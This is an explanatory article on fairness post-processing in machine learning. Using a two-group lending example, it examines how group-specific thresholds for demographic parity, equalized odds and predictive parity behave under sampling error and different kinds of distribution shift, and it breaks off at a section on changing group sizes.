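# Does fairness post-processing still hold when the deployment population shifts?

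## What is fairness post-processing, and what does the i.i.d. assumption say?

Fairness post-processing adjusts the decisions of a trained prediction model to make them more equal between groups of people, such as men and women or different racial groups. It leaves the model unchanged and alters only how the model's output becomes a decision, usually by giving each group its own cut-off score. Hardt, Price and Srebro gave the method its best-known form in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still describes it as a standard tool for equalizing error rates.

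Models of this kind inform decisions in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. An analyst chooses the cut-offs using past cases with known outcomes. The system is then used on different people, often in a later year and sometimes in another town. Whether results remain equal across groups depends on how closely these people resemble those in the past cases.

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) distinguish post-processing from two alternatives by where each intervenes. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training by adding a fairness constraint to the model's objective. Post-processing needs neither the raw data nor the training code, so it may be the only option for an organisation that bought its model.

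### A lender with two groups

Take a lender whose model turns each application into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for people likelier to repay. The lender approves everybody above a threshold. Applicants belong to group A or group B. Repayment is the positive outcome and approval the positive decision. (In work on criminal risk scores the positive outcome is usually reoffending, so a false positive there hurts the person, while here it gets them a loan.)

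Real lenders rarely learn how the people they refuse would have repaid. Suppose for now that this one does, for 1,000 past applicants from each group. Sorting them by decision and outcome gives one confusion table per group, here side by side:

| | A, repays | A, defaults | B, repays | B, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 | 255 | 245 |
| Refused | 100 | 400 | 45 | 455 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |

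Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Meaning at the lender | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | share of the group that repays | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate | share of the group that gets approval | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of repayers who get approval | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of defaulters who get approval | 0.20 | 0.35 |
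| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of approved applicants who repay | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Prevalence, TPR and FPR fix the other two. With π for prevalence, the formulas in Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, are:

acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For group A, the first line gives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50. For group B, it gives 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.255 + 0.245 = 0.50.

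Each common fairness criterion requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, and the lender meets it exactly. Equalized odds requires equal TPR and equal FPR, but the lender's TPRs differ by 0.05 and its FPRs by 0.15. Equality of opportunity requires only equal TPR, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Predictive parity requires equal PPV, and the lender is far from meeting it, since four in five approved applicants from group A repay, compared with roughly one in two from group B.

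Could better thresholds satisfy everything at once? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they cannot when prevalence differs. The definitions alone imply that

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B. If both groups had the same PPV and TPR, group B's FPR would have to be 3/7 of group A's, which violates equalized odds unless the model makes no false positives or never approves a repayer. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant reoffends. In the Florida data she used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a score with roughly equal PPV had to have unequal error rates.

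The choice between criteria therefore matters. Some people defend demographic parity because they think all groups have an equal claim to the good being allocated. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out even a perfect model. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, a lender who could foresee every default would approve exactly those applicants, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds.

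### How the thresholds come about

Demographic parity is the easy case because the lender needs only scores and group labels, not outcomes, to set the thresholds. To approve half of each group, the lender sets each group's threshold at that group's median score.

Equalizing error rates takes more work because the analyst must know who repaid. Hardt and colleagues start by drawing a curve for each group. Each threshold gives the group an FPR and a TPR, which they plot as a point with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. A very high threshold approves nobody, which puts the point at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, both rates rise until everybody is approved at (1, 1). These points trace the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters in that group, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

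For equality of opportunity the two groups must sit at the same height. The analyst picks a TPR, call it ρ, and finds in each group the threshold that a share ρ of the repayers exceed. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, write this threshold as a quantile:

θ_a = F_a⁻¹(1 − ρ)

where F_a is the cumulative distribution of scores among the repayers of group a. For a TPR of 0.80, each group's threshold is the 20th percentile of its own repayers' scores. What remains is the choice of ρ. Each value has a cost in bad loans and lost customers, and that cost is a convex function of ρ, so a simple search that keeps narrowing the range finds the best value. A continuous curve passes through every height, which means that one fixed threshold per group is always enough.

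Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must match in both height and horizontal position, which puts them at the same point. Two ROC curves may meet only at the useless corners, where the lender approves everybody or nobody. If they also cross elsewhere, that point may still give poor lending decisions.

The lender can solve this by using two thresholds for a group and randomizing between them. Applicants above the upper threshold get a loan, those below the lower one do not, and those in between are approved with a fixed probability p. The group's rates are then a weighted average of the rates at the two thresholds, so its point lies on the straight line between two points of its curve. By varying the thresholds and p, the lender can reach any point between the diagonal and the group's curve (or the straight line that bridges a dent in the curve). The points available to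 both groups are those in the overlap of the two regions. The best ones lie on the overlap's upper edge, where the group whose scores predict worst at a given FPR limits the true positive rate for both groups.

The lender's figures show how much adjustment this can require, even if the analyst sees only the yes/no decisions and not the scores. Group A has an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.80, while group B has 0.35 and 0.85. If the lender randomly rejects 1 in 61 of the group B applicants it used to approve, both of B's rates shrink by the factor 60/61, to 0.344 and 0.836. If it also randomly approves 11 in 61 (about 18%) of the group A applicants it used to reject, A's FPR becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 11/61 = 0.344 and its TPR becomes 0.80 + 0.20 × 11/61 = 0.836. Both rates now match group B's, so equalized odds holds exactly.

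If the groups are equally large and both kinds of mistake count equally, no other random adjustment of those yes/no decisions meets equalized odds with fewer mistakes. But four out of five of the extra loans in group A go to people who will default, and the acceptance rates have moved to 0.59 and 0.49, so the decisions no longer satisfy demographic parity. An analyst who has the scores can usually meet equalized odds with fewer mistakes. Suppose the lender instead keeps its original decisions, which approve half of each group.

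Hardt and colleagues measured how much profit a lender would keep under each criterion, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They grouped people by race and counted a debt at least 90 days overdue as a default. They assumed the lender would break even if 18% of its borrowers defaulted. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equality of opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit more than equality of opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one for which the scores worked worst.

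A simpler objection to using different thresholds for different groups is that the rule also openly uses group membership. This is serious in American lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds. But hiding group membership from the model is no substitute for separate thresholds, because many features correlate slightly with membership, and a model with enough of them can reconstruct it.

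The statistical case for the method is strong. Hardt and colleagues proved that thresholds on a nearly ideal score give a nearly ideal fair classifier. With losses between 0 and 1, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 times the distance between the score and the best possible one, where distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds, groups and outcomes, between the shares of people whom the two scores place above the threshold. In 2023 Cruz and Hardt tested the idea on about 11,000 models, mostly built from US census survey data. Group thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every pre-processing and in-processing method they could run, at every level of remaining inequality. More recently Jiang and Dobriban used mixtures of group thresholds to bring demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all within a set tolerance on two standard datasets, one of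 them COMPAS. Exact equality on all three would have conflicted with Chouldechova's formula.

### Where the i.i.d. assumption comes in

All of these results concern one population and assume that its cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each case is a triple (X, A, Y) of the applicant's features, group and outcome. The i.i.d. assumption means that every case, past or future, is an independent draw from the same distribution P.

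*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes such a distribution as a fixed table with one row per type of person and a weight on each row. Sampling means picking rows in proportion to their weights, and the table stays the same however many rows are picked. Human populations are nothing like this, as the chapter acknowledges. They change, sometimes fast, and the decisions people receive can alter what they do next.

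The lender first relies on the i.i.d. assumption when it fits the thresholds. It wants to equalize rates under P, but it has only a labelled sample, meaning cases with known outcomes. Jiang and Dobriban explicitly assume that the cases used for post-processing are i.i.d. draws from P. Hardt and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome is known. With two groups and yes/no decisions and outcomes, this distribution consists of eight probabilities, which the lender can estimate accurately from a large sample.

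Testing the thresholds also relies on the i.i.d. assumption. Good practice is to test them on labelled cases that were not used to choose them. Cruz and Hardt trained their models on 60% of each dataset, fitted thresholds on another 20%, and measured accuracy and inequality on the last 20%. In their main experiments, all three portions came from the same 2018 survey. If the fitting cases and the test cases both come from P, the gaps between groups should differ across the two sets only by sampling error.

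The i.i.d. assumption matters most, and has the least evidence behind it, after the system is deployed. The thresholds equalize the lender's rates among next year's applicants only to the extent that those applicants also come from P. Nobody has tested that, because next year's applicants were in neither part of the sample. The deployed rule takes in only scores and group labels, so the lender cannot compute a TPR or an FPR until loans fall due.

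From here on, the *source* is the distribution on which the lender fitted and tested its correction, and the *target* is the distribution on which the lender uses it. Kallus and Zhou stress that the target is not the held-out test set. If a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, its test set also contains only approved applicants, whereas the target includes everyone who applies.

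### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the source and target distributions. In *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, add a type in which prevalence can change differently in each group.

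| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of features | the chance of a positive outcome given features and group | An advertising campaign attracts more people with short credit histories, who repay as often as such people always did. |
| Group-conditional prevalence shift | prevalence within groups | the features of positives and of negatives in each group | Layoffs lower the share of group B that repays, while repayers' files and defaulters' files look as they did before. |
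| Demographic shift | the sizes of the groups | everything within each group | A new branch raises group B from a fifth of applicants to a third. |
| Concept shift | the relation between features and outcome | often the mix of features | Short contracts become normal, and frequent job changes stop being a sign of trouble. |

Each kind disturbs a different set of group rates, and some leave certain rates untouched.

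The second and fourth rows overlap more than the table suggests. Suppose a credit file is twice as common among repayers as among defaulters. If half of the group repays, an applicant with that file repays with probability 2/3. If only 30% repay, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.46, even though the mix of files among repayers and among defaulters is the same as before. A prevalence shift therefore also changes what a file implies about repayment. The group's old and new repayment rates are enough to calculate the whole change, whereas other concept shifts have no such rule.

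Asiaee and Aryan find group-conditional prevalence shift most believable when the underlying risk has changed but the signs of that risk have not, as when a disease becomes more common in one group but produces the same symptoms. They also use an older term for it, "group-conditional prior probability shift." Ordinary label shift concerns prevalence in the whole population.

Barrainkua and colleagues note that most shifts in practice combine more than one of the four kinds. A lender that opens branches in a new region during a recession will probably see new proportions of A and B, unfamiliar credit files and lower repayment in the same quarter.

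## What does a good result on held-out labelled data establish?

Suppose the lender fits thresholds for equality of opportunity and then tests them on held-out labelled cases. The test set contains 1,000 repayers from group A and 200 from group B, and the thresholds approve 80% of each, so the measured gap in TPR is zero. If the i.i.d. assumption holds, the lender can treat the measured rates as estimates of next year's rates. The accuracy of each estimate depends on how many repayers it is based on.

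### The margin of error on a gap

A rate p measured on n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.013 for group A and √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028 for group B. The variances add, so the gap between the two rates has a standard error of √(0.013² + 0.028²) = 0.031. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.06. A measured gap of zero is therefore compatible with a real gap of six percentage points in either direction. With a gap that size, the lender would turn away six more of every hundred good borrowers in one group than in the other.

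Group B contributes five sixths of the variance. Adding a million repayers from group A would reduce the margin only to 0.055, whereas adding 200 from group B would reduce it to 0.046. For this reason, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes the number of cases in the smallest group as the natural measure of sample size when estimating demographic parity.

Combining attributes quickly produces very small groups. Two sexes, four racial groups and five age bands already make 40 groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which leaves most of them nearly empty. The bootstrap, a common method that estimates a margin of error by resampling the data many times, also becomes unreliable in extremely small groups.

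Even the size of the group overstates the evidence for TPR, because TPR is calculated only from repayers. If 30% of group B repays, the lender needs about 667 applicants to find 200 repayers, and the other 467 don't affect the estimate. Demographic parity uses all 667. Suppose the test set also holds 2,000 applicants from group A, and the lender approves half of each group. The margin on the gap in acceptance rates is then 0.044, compared with 0.06 for TPR on the same data. Equalized odds also includes the FPR gap, which is calculated from defaulters, so its precision depends on the smallest of four subgroups, the repayers and defaulters in each group.

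Demographic parity does not depend on outcomes, so it can also be tested on more recent data. The fitting procedure in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) uses only features and group labels, from i.i.d. cases not used to build the score, so a lender can fit and test its thresholds on this month's applicants. To test equalized odds, the lender has to wait for repayments, so the test data always come from people who applied at least one loan term ago.

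### Why the tuning data cannot also be the test

The TPR gap is zero by construction on the cases that the lender used to set its thresholds. If those cases include 200 repayers from group B and the lender sets the group's threshold at the 40th lowest of their scores, exactly 160 of them score higher, so group B's TPR on these cases is 0.80 however the scores are distributed.

If scores are continuous and a lender sets a threshold at the k-th lowest score among n sampled repayers, the share of all repayers who score below it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. For k = 40 and n = 200, the standard deviation of that share is 0.028, the same as the standard error of a true positive rate (TPR) measured on 200 repayers. If the lender fits thresholds on 1,000 repayers from one group and 200 from the other, the real TPR gap between the groups can be six points even though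 it was zero on the tuning data.

A fresh test set of the same size adds its own sampling error, so the gap measured on it will fall within about 8.6 percentage points of zero 95% of the time. A lender that finds a test gap of eight points therefore has no good reason yet to think that the population has changed.

Analysts can also spoil a test set gradually. If they try thirty corrections on it and keep the one with the smallest gap, they have tuned on the test set, and the measured gap will probably be smaller than the true one. Cruz and Hardt avoided this by choosing even the base model without looking at their test data.

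### What a finite sample can guarantee

A good result on held-out data cannot establish that two rates are exactly equal in the population. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with two people in one cell and three in the other. The first cell's rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the two match only when both are 0 or both are 1. Near-matches are easy to find in larger samples, but a match in the sample almost never means an exact match in the population.

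They therefore ask for a gap of at most α in both TPR and FPR, and propose a simple test that raises an alarm when the larger of the two sample gaps exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test tells a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of α or more, provided that

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² × P_min)

where P_min is the share of all cases in the rarest combination of group and outcome. At a lender with equally large groups, that combination is the repayers in group B, who make up 15% of applicants. For α = 0.06 and δ = 0.05 the formula asks for about 190,000 applicants. This is very cautious, since the bound has to hold for every distribution; the ordinary calculation needs about 7,300 to get the margin on the TPR gap down to 0.03. The more useful part is how n scales. Halving the tolerated gap takes four times as many cases, and halving the share of the rarest cell takes twice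 as many.

Woodworth and colleagues also proved that fitting a correction takes a sample of the same order of size as detecting a gap, however complex the underlying model is. This is because correcting yes/no decisions requires learning only four numbers: the probability of approval for each combination of original decision and group. A fairness constraint imposed during training has to hold across every model that training could have produced, and they constructed a case in which the leftover gap grows with the number of candidate models. They recommended using both a training constraint and a correction, with the correction fitted on fresh data.

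Later work turned such bounds into usable procedures. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) uses the Beta distribution to compute, for each pair of thresholds, the probability that the real gap exceeds α. It discards every pair whose probability is above δ and chooses the most accurate of the rest. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but it requires i.i.d. cases within each combination of group and outcome. For α = 0.06 and δ = 0.05, it also requires at least 60 people per group for demographic parity, 60 repayers per group for equality of opportunity, and 71 people in each of the four cells for equalized odds. At these minimum sizes, the only pair sure to qualify may be one that refuses nearly everybody.

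Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues and with FairBayes, a threshold method whose guarantee assumes unlimited data. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 i.i.d. cases. FairBayes and FaiREE were set to keep the TPR gap below 0.08, while the Hardt method was set to target a gap of zero.

| Method | Average TPR gap | Gap exceeded in 5% of runs | Accuracy |
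|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | 0.061 | 0.146 | 0.472 |
| FairBayes | 0.117 | 0.265 | 0.663 |
| FaiREE | 0.028 | 0.073 | 0.621 |

The population did not shift in these simulations. The first two methods missed their targets because they treated estimates from a modest sample as exact. FaiREE was reliable, but its accuracy was four points lower than FairBayes's. On real census records of about 45,000 people, the difference was much smaller, with FaiREE at 0.845 and FairBayes at 0.847 for an allowed gap of 0.07. But when Li and colleagues required equalized odds within 0.07 on the same records, FaiREE's accuracy fell to 0.512. It returned to 0.845 when they relaxed the limit to 0.10.

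*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) proves that this kind of collapse reflects a limit on every algorithm. To keep the real gap under a target α, their procedure keeps the measured gap under α − ε, where ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If α is smaller than roughly ε, any method that guarantees the gap must lose a fixed amount of accuracy on some distributions, however good the model. Above that level, their post-processing loses accuracy at the slowest possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem is about rates and gives no usable sample size. With the constants in the proof, ε for 200 repayers would be greater than 1, the largest possible gap, though Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest value. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives a sample-size result for post-processing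 with more than two possible decisions.

### Post-processing against other methods

Bad decisions can easily produce a small fairness gap, so accuracy matters as well. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) restates the optimality theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which covers post-processing that starts from the best possible score.

A counterexample from Woodworth and colleagues shows that the condition on the score is essential. In it, half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and a single yes/no feature matches it 90% of the time, independently of group once the outcome is known. A classifier trained only to minimize errors will rely on group membership and ignore the feature, so its TPR is 1 in one group and 0 in the other. Post-processing those decisions can achieve equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, which is right half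 of the time. Predicting from the feature alone would also satisfy equalized odds and would be right 90% of the time.

The information was lost when the model reduced each person to a yes or a no. If the model had produced probabilities from both inputs, group thresholds could have recovered the better rule. Woodworth and colleagues found the same failure with probability-like scores when the model could use very few features. An organisation that receives only decisions from its vendor, or scores from a crude model, has no guarantee that post-processing is close to the best it could do.

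This never happened with real data in Cruz and Hardt's 2023 comparison, which aimed to correct two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap, and they had often started the other methods from a better model. Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any allowed gap. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained with a fairness constraint and sets the group thresholds to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. All models can then be compared on the quality of their scores.

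Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five census tasks, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 settings each. No model beat the most accurate one with group thresholds applied by more than the margin of error. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, and Cruz and Hardt then unprocessed it. Their result therefore supports adjusting the best available score, however the model was trained.

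The census tasks had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, so even a fifth of the data made a large test set. The ranking of methods was the same on a health survey of 49,075 people, the only dataset whose test cases came from a later round of collection, but the intervals were by far the widest. Most organisations that fit group thresholds have samples smaller than a census, and the ranking may be much less clear for them.

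Results from a real institution are also less encouraging. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to study a system that predicts which students will finish their programmes. They simulated a college that had bought the system and could not change the model, and tried six corrections. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups already better off, because the implementations used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. These findings are compatible with those of Cruz and Hardt, who optimized thresholds for a single criterion and judged them on it. McConvey and colleagues also looked at which groups bore which errors, and found that fairness measures could converge while some groups' errors stayed the same or got worse.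 A good test result covers the criterion and groups the analyst measured, and a college may care about others.

### The error that a larger sample leaves in place

All of the margins and guarantees above concern the source. The lender wants to know the gap in the target, and its total error has two parts:

measured gap − target gap = (measured gap − source gap) + (source gap − target gap)

The first bracket is sampling error. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many test cases would cut the lender's margin from 0.06 to 0.006. The second bracket is the effect of a changed population. The i.i.d. assumption sets it to zero, and more source data does not reduce it.

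Suppose the real gap in the source population is zero, but next year more of group B's repayers have short credit histories and score lower, so only 74% of group B's repayers clear the old threshold. Group A's rate stays at 80%. The target gap is then six points, whether the lender tested on 200 repayers from group B or on 20,000. A six-point gap would lie at the edge of the 95% interval from the small test set, but with the large one the lender would report a gap of zero, give or take 0.6 points, and be wrong by ten times the stated margin.

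The lender cannot find the problem by examining the held-out set more closely. The source distribution is the same whether applicants later stay as they were or group B's scores fall, so any held-out sample is equally likely in both cases. To tell them apart, the lender needs data from the target population or outside knowledge about what will change.

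## Which group rates change under which kind of shift?

A lender that knows what kind of shift is coming can work out which of its measured rates will still be accurate. To do so, it needs the two identities given earlier for the acceptance rate and PPV, which are derived by counting people.

Take 1,000 applicants from one group. Of these, 1,000 × π repay, and the lender approves a share TPR of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − π) default, and the lender approves a share FPR of those. Adding the approvals and dividing by 1,000 gives

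acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

The right-hand version is linear in π. As long as TPR and FPR stay fixed, each extra percentage point of prevalence raises the acceptance rate by 0.60 percentage points in the lender's group A and 0.50 in group B.

PPV is approved repayers as a share of all approvals, so it equals π × TPR divided by the acceptance rate. Rearranging Chouldechova's formula gives a simpler version in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

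PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

Doctors use the same rule when they multiply the odds of disease before a test by the test's likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, to get the odds after a positive result (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). In group B, the odds of repayment are 3/7 and the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.35 = 2.43, so the odds among approved applicants are 1.04, which corresponds to the PPV of 0.51.

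Both identities hold in any population. The kinds of shift differ in which of π, TPR and FPR they can change.

### When prevalence changes within groups

Suppose economic conditions improve for group B and its prevalence rises from 0.30 to 0.50, but the mix of files among its repayers and among its defaulters stays the same as last year. Because the lender's rule uses only the file and the group, 850 of every 1,000 repayers in group B will still clear the threshold, as will 350 of every 1,000 defaulters.

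| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| FPR | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| PPV | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Asiaee and Aryan prove that TPR and FPR do not change under a group-conditional prevalence shift, for any score and any thresholds, so a rule that satisfies equalized odds in the source also satisfies it in the target. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) had already noted this invariance in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. The proof requires no assumptions about the model's quality. Violations of equalized odds also persist, so this lender's gaps of 0.05 in TPR and 0.15 in FPR do not change.

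The shift does change how well the lender meets the other criteria. Group A still has an acceptance rate of 0.50, so demographic parity, which held exactly before the shift, now fails by ten percentage points. The gap in PPV shrinks from 0.29 to 0.09, which brings the lender closer to predictive parity.

Things look different at a lender that had enforced equalized odds. With the random adjustment described earlier, both groups had a TPR of 0.836 and an FPR of 0.344. When error rates are equal, the gap in acceptance rates is

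(π_A − π_B) × (TPR − FPR)

which was 0.2 × 0.492, or about 0.10. If group B's prevalence then rises to 0.50, the gap disappears without anyone touching a threshold. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses this pair of criteria from the same identity. Under equalized odds, demographic parity requires either equal prevalence or decisions that carry no information about repayment.

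### Why demographic parity rarely survives

Asiaee and Aryan also prove an impossibility theorem. Write Δ for TPR − FPR in a group, π for its prevalence in the source and π′ for its prevalence in the target. If demographic parity holds in the source, then

FPR_A + π_A × Δ_A = FPR_B + π_B × Δ_B

If it also holds in the target, the same equation is true with π′ in place of π. Subtracting one from the other leaves

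(π′_A − π_A) × Δ_A = (π′_B − π_B) × Δ_B

Parity can survive a change in prevalence if Δ is zero in both groups, meaning the lender approves defaulters and repayers at the same rate. Otherwise, the changes in prevalence must shift both groups' acceptance rates by the same amount. At the lender, this requires group A's change in prevalence to be five sixths (0.50/0.60) of group B's. For example, if prevalence rises by 10 points in group A and 12 in group B, both acceptance rates rise to 0.56 and parity holds. If prevalence changes in only one group, parity fails unless Δ is zero in that group.

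Parity does not generally survive when prevalence changes by the same proportion in both groups, although Asiaee and Aryan say it does in a remark next to the theorem. Their remark contradicts the theorem. Multiplying both of the lender's prevalences by 1.5 takes group A from 0.50 to 0.75 and group B from 0.30 to 0.45. The acceptance rates become 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65 and 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.575. Where parity holds at the start, a proportional change preserves it only if the two groups have the same FPR, so an analyst should check the balance equation rather than whether the change is proportional.

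Asiaee and Aryan describe the exception for predictive parity only as a nonlinear constraint on the prevalences, but it follows directly from the odds formula. Because each group's likelihood ratio is fixed, the odds of repayment among its approved applicants change by the same factor as the odds in the whole group. Predictive parity still holds if that factor is the same in both groups. If the factors differ, it fails, unless the lender never approves a defaulter. Parity would hold, for example, if the odds doubled in both groups, raising the prevalence from 0.50 to 0.67 in one and from 0.30 to 0.46 in the other.

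To check the theory, Asiaee and Aryan simulated two groups whose positives and negatives each had a fixed distribution over two features. They set the groups' prevalences to 0.3 and 0.5 in the source and varied them in the target from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized-odds gap, here the TPR gap plus the FPR gap, stayed near 0.03. The gap in acceptance rates ranged from near zero to more than 0.2 and followed the predicted line. The simulation holds the feature distributions within positives and negatives fixed by design, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real populations change in this way.

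They also resampled Adult, a standard set of US census records, to give men and women different shares of high earners. A model with unadapted thresholds had a parity gap of 0.216 when the two shares were 0.08 and 0.45, and 0.189 when they were 0.15 and 0.40. When the shares were 0.20 and 0.25, the gap was still 0.149. If men and women had had equal error rates, that last gap could not have been more than 0.05, so most of it came from thresholds that treated men and women with the same income differently.

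A more accurate model makes demographic parity more sensitive to changes in prevalence. The acceptance rate changes one for one with prevalence if the model is perfect (Δ = 1), and stays constant if the model is a coin toss (Δ = 0). Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the transfer of fairness, and derive a worst-case bound on it.

### When the mix of features changes

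Equalized odds has no such protection under covariate shift, even if the score is perfect. Suppose every applicant in one group has a score of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and each score equals that applicant's chance of repaying. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or above. Before the shift, 30% of the group scores 0.2, 40% scores 0.5 and 30% scores 0.8.

Of 1,000 applicants, 500 are repayers and 500 are defaulters. Among the repayers, 60 have the lowest score, 200 the middle one and 240 the highest. The lender approves 440 repayers, for a TPR of 0.88, and 260 defaulters, for an FPR of 0.52.

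Now an advertising campaign changes the shares of applicants with the lowest, middle and highest scores to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. People with a given score repay as often as before, but there are now 120, 100 and 160 repayers at the three scores. The lender approves 260 of the 380 repayers, so TPR falls to 0.68. It approves 140 of the 620 defaulters, so FPR falls to 0.23. If the thresholds had equalized both rates exactly and the campaign did not reach the other group, the groups now differ by 20 points in TPR and 29 in FPR.

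TPR is an average over a group's repayers, and the campaign changed who the repayers are, raising the share with the lowest score from 12% to 32%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) discusses the same effect between groups under the name infra-marginality. Groups usually differ in how risk is spread among their members, so a common threshold usually gives them different error rates, and FPR is particularly sensitive to the base rate. A covariate shift likewise changes how risk is spread within a single group, so the same threshold usually gives that group different error rates before and after the shift.

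Whether the lender has become less fair is debatable. Every applicant with a score of 0.5 still gets a loan, and the score still means the same thing. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* warns that a difference in error rates can come from discrimination or from different risk distributions, and that these causes are hard to tell apart. On that view, the new gap is poor evidence of unfair treatment. Someone who adopted equalized odds to give creditworthy people in both groups the same chance of a loan will disagree, because that chance has dropped from 88% to 68% in one group.

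PPV changes less in this example, from 0.63 to 0.65, because it is the average score of the people the lender approves. Under covariate shift with exact scores, it always stays between the lowest and highest approved scores. Real scores are usually correct only on average among people who share them, so a change in which people share a score can also make that score miscalibrated.

### When the features change their meaning

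The campaign also reduced the group's prevalence from 0.50 to 0.38. A prevalence shift or a concept shift could have produced the same fall. In the concept-shift case, the three scores keep their original shares, but people with a score of 0.5 now repay only 20% of the time, perhaps because short contracts have become normal. The table compares the three cases.

| | Before | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift | Concept shift |
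|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| TPR | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| FPR | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| PPV | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

A lender that knows only that repayment fell by 12 points cannot tell which of its rates changed or in which direction. FPR, for example, falls by more than half in one case and rises in another.

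Concept shift, by definition, doesn't guarantee that any rate stays the same. The acceptance rate stays at 0.70 here only because the mix of features doesn't change in this example. Acceptance rates never change when the mix stays the same, so demographic parity still holds under this special kind of concept shift. That can be misleading, because the lender's acceptance rates stay the same while its loans go bad much more often.

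The size of the effect depends on which features lose their meaning and how much the predictions for each group rely on them. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, simulated a flu test that uses age group, virus exposure and body temperature. Some clinics took temperatures themselves while others relied on patients' own readings, so the same reading meant different things at different sites. As the difference between sites grew, a standard model lost accuracy. A model without temperature kept its accuracy but violated equalized odds across age groups more than the standard model did. Adding a fairness constraint during training (in-processing) kept accuracy stable and violations low.

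That constraint could transfer because the simulated sites differed only in how they measured temperature and in their proportions of adults and children. Within each age group, the relationship between exposure and flu was the same at every site. If a model used only age and exposure, each age group's TPR and FPR were therefore the same across sites.

### When only the sizes of the groups change

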